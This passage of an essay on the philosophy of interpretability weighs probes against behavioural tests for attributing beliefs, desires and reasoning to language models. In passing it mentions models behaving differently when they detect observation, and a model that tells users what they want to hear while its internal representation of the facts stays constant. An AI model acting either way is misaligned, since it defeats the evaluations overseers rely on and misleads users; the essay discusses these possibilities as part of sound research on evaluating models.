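In ordinary training examples, the evidence favours the same statements that the task calls for, so e and c are equal. A probe that follows the evidence (a = 2, b = 0) then gives the same readings as one that follows the task (a = 0, b = 2). But if the evidence counts against a statement that the task requires the model to assume, the first probe reads −2 and the second reads +2.

Probes can therefore help to separate belief from acceptance if researchers vary the evidence and the purpose independently. Friedman and Duede are right that the situation has to vary, but that doesn't mean researchers have to measure behaviour. They fairly describe designing suitable data for a probe as "a research task in itself". When Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe on opposite-day examples, they removed one such confusion, but the probe's readings still reversed in a conversation about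 chakras.

However, the readings would not show that the model uses the state. To find out, researchers could change the state and see whether the model stops relying on the statement in both tasks, which requires looking at its outputs.

Behavioural tests have already revealed a difference of this sort that a standard truth probe did not detect. Slocum and colleagues put a false claim only in the prompt, and models often gave it up when challenged, much as someone who had merely accepted it would.

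### Varying the conversation

Friedman and Duede propose studying language models as participants in conversations. Researchers would vary a model's training and standing instructions, the kinds of prompt it receives, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They would record which tools it uses as well as what it writes, partly because models' descriptions of what they are doing are often wrong.

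One of their examples is a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues. The team asked models for their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. The models then debated the question, faced attempts to persuade them, or read and did research about it. When the team repeated the questions and choices, both the models' stated views and their choices had shifted significantly.

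Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without saying that the models believe anything. Such a report is enough for a developer who wants to know whether long conversations make a model less predictable. But the experiment also doesn't show whether the models changed their minds or just went along with the conversation. Probes were supposed to be too coarse to answer that kind of question. To find out, the team would have to make further changes to the purpose and evidence.

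Made-up answers are another example. Sui, Duede and colleagues found in 2024 that these tend to read more like stories than other answers do, so an unusually story-like answer deserves extra checking. This warning sign requires no access to activations, but like a probe, it relies on a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. For example, an accurate account of a shipwreck may also read like a story, and a model can invent a statistic in dry prose.

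Friedman and Duede want behavioural tests to be severe in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. Suppose a hypothesis has a 95% chance of passing a test if it is true. If it has a 5% chance of passing when false, a pass multiplies the odds in its favour by 19. If it has an 80% chance of passing when false, a pass multiplies them by only about 1.2. The same standard applies to evidence from inside the network. The flexible maps, for instance, fit untrained networks perfectly, so a good fit was not a severe test of which algorithm a network uses.

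Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them, which makes severe behavioural tests harder to design. Evidence from a model's internals that it has recognised a test is therefore a reason not to trust the result.

They expect interpretability research to produce important results, but think these will be only part of the story, and not the largest part. They don't want people to stop attributing attitudes to models. They are open to a view called mindshaping, on which saying that someone has a belief or goal helps to make them act accordingly, and they allow that this might work on language models too. They also don't say that a claim about an inner state is meaningless unless it predicts an output. Their proposal is mainly about usefulness, since they think researchers can answer many practical questions without deciding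 whether models have mental states.

### Full access to the inside

One of those practical questions is what people owe to language models, and we may be unable to answer it without deciding whether models have desires. Goldstein and Levinstein note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that one important account of harm appeals to the satisfaction of desires. On that account, knowing how a model behaves in many conversations would settle what we owe it only if the behaviour also showed whether the model has desires.

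Goldstein and Levinstein look for inner representations of the world and dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief and desire involves some combination of the two. They argue that there is strong evidence for the representations, such as inner states that carry information about the world and affect what a model says. It is less clear whether the dispositions are stable enough. Programs built on language models can now plan a piece of software, write it, test it and revise the plan when something fails, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. But users supply the goals, and the programs generally start each session with no memory of the last.

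They think instability may be the most serious problem, since a small change in wording can change a model's answer. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it does not believe everything it says. Evidence from inside the model could help decide between these replies. If the model is telling people what they want to hear, some representation of the facts might stay constant while its answers change.

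Goldstein and Levinstein think questions like this are easier for those who take beliefs to be inner representations with the right role than for those who take them to be whatever best explains behaviour. They argue that behavioural evidence about language models is limited, while "we have perfect internal access". Friedman and Duede doubt that such access would be either necessary or sufficient for finding out whether a model has desires. They think we need to understand how the model behaves across different environments.

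The conflict here is smaller than it seems, because anyone who has a network's weights can run it on any input. Full access to the inside therefore includes access to behaviour, though the reverse is not true, as networks A and B show. Even researchers who know the value of every activation need experiments to discover what role a representation plays, and Goldstein and Levinstein's own standard requires some of those experiments to be about action.

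Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than Friedman and Duede. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have beliefs and desires because they answer questions and make suggestions. According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever also hold that mechanistic findings are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. They imagine a "Chomsky module" that constrains what a brain does without being directly involved in its neural circuits. Someone who studied only the firing of neurons would never find the module, but would need it to explain how the brain works.

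Mechanistic findings are plausibly not necessary, since people knew about one another's beliefs long before anyone could study a brain. The imagined module is a weaker argument about artificial networks, because a network's weights and input determine its scores for the next word, and nothing outside that computation can affect them. A constraint might be spread across so many weights that current methods miss it, but that would be a limitation of the methods. Evidence can also be valuable without being necessary or sufficient, as fingerprints are in a burglary investigation.

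### A second behaviourism

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, appears to take the opposite side from Friedman and Duede. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether an interrogator could tell a machine from a person. Konigsberg argues that AI researchers have since treated correct outputs as sufficient evidence of intelligence, repeating a mistake psychologists had made. From 1913, when John B. Watson called for a science of behaviour alone, until the late 1950s, many psychologists excluded inner processes from their explanations. They could record that a child said "goed" instead of "went", but could not explain it by a rule the child had learned.

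He mainly argues that a correct output does not show which mechanism produced it. A model may solve a problem by reasoning about it or by recalling a very similar one. The difference matters when a hospital uses the model for a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms, because there may be no similar case to recall.

Konigsberg describes how researchers added irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems, such as a remark about books on a shelf in a question about the price of apples. Some models' accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. He concludes that the models were matching problems to ones they remembered, and says the researchers had to go beyond the behavioural framework to discover this. His conclusion about matching is a little too strong, because a pupil who understands arithmetic may also assume that every number in a question matters.

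The researchers also studied only behaviour. They changed the input and looked at the answers, as Friedman and Duede recommend. Konigsberg's criticism of behavioural evaluation is about scores on a fixed set of questions, whereas Friedman and Duede mean outputs across many situations. Much of their apparent conflict comes from this difference in wording.

His best example from psychology also relies on behaviour. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two pictures and asked whether they were of the same object. People took about one second longer to answer for every 60 degrees of difference between the two orientations, which suggested that they were turning the object in their minds at a steady speed. Response times are as observable as answers, but psychologists had become willing to explain them by an inner process, and to choose between theories of that process by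 what each predicted.

A disagreement remains. Konigsberg thinks that behavioural evidence is indispensable but never sufficient for claims about process, and he wants researchers to look inside networks as well. This is mostly a point about evidence, though it assumes that questions about process make sense even when the outputs are the same. He also says that anyone who claims that a system reasons must say what would count against the claim. His list includes failure on altered problems, failure to apply a skill elsewhere and a finding about the mechanism. He would therefore allow a claim that only a mechanistic finding could refute.

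### Explanations that could turn out to be wrong

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same demand as part of their definition of the whole field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They require explanations to be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation could show them to be wrong. They also require them to be about the network itself, to refer to things that really exist in it, and to describe how causes lead step by step to the output.

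Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the network's activations. For network A, with its cancelled verdict, the explanation "it always has a margin of 0.5 and computes no verdict" gives the right output every time, so no output could falsify it. But it predicts 0 where the network has +1 or −1, so a single reading of that activation would show that it is wrong.

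Falsifiability is a different requirement from having to predict behaviour to mean anything, because an explanation can be open to refutation without predicting any difference in outputs. Karl Popper, who made the idea famous, used it to distinguish science from other kinds of claim, not as a test of meaning. If a researcher says that a network has a certain goal but explains away every contrary output and internal measurement, the claim is no longer falsifiable and so is not scientific by Popper's standard, although people may still understand it.

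Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that an explanation of a network may not explain a larger system that contains it, such as a program that runs the network many times and lets it use other software. This limit supports part of the case for studying behaviour. Suppose such a program writes its plan in a file and consults the file before each step. A researcher who probes the network might find only that it is about to open the file. To learn what the program is trying to do, the researcher would have to read the plan and see whether the program follows it.
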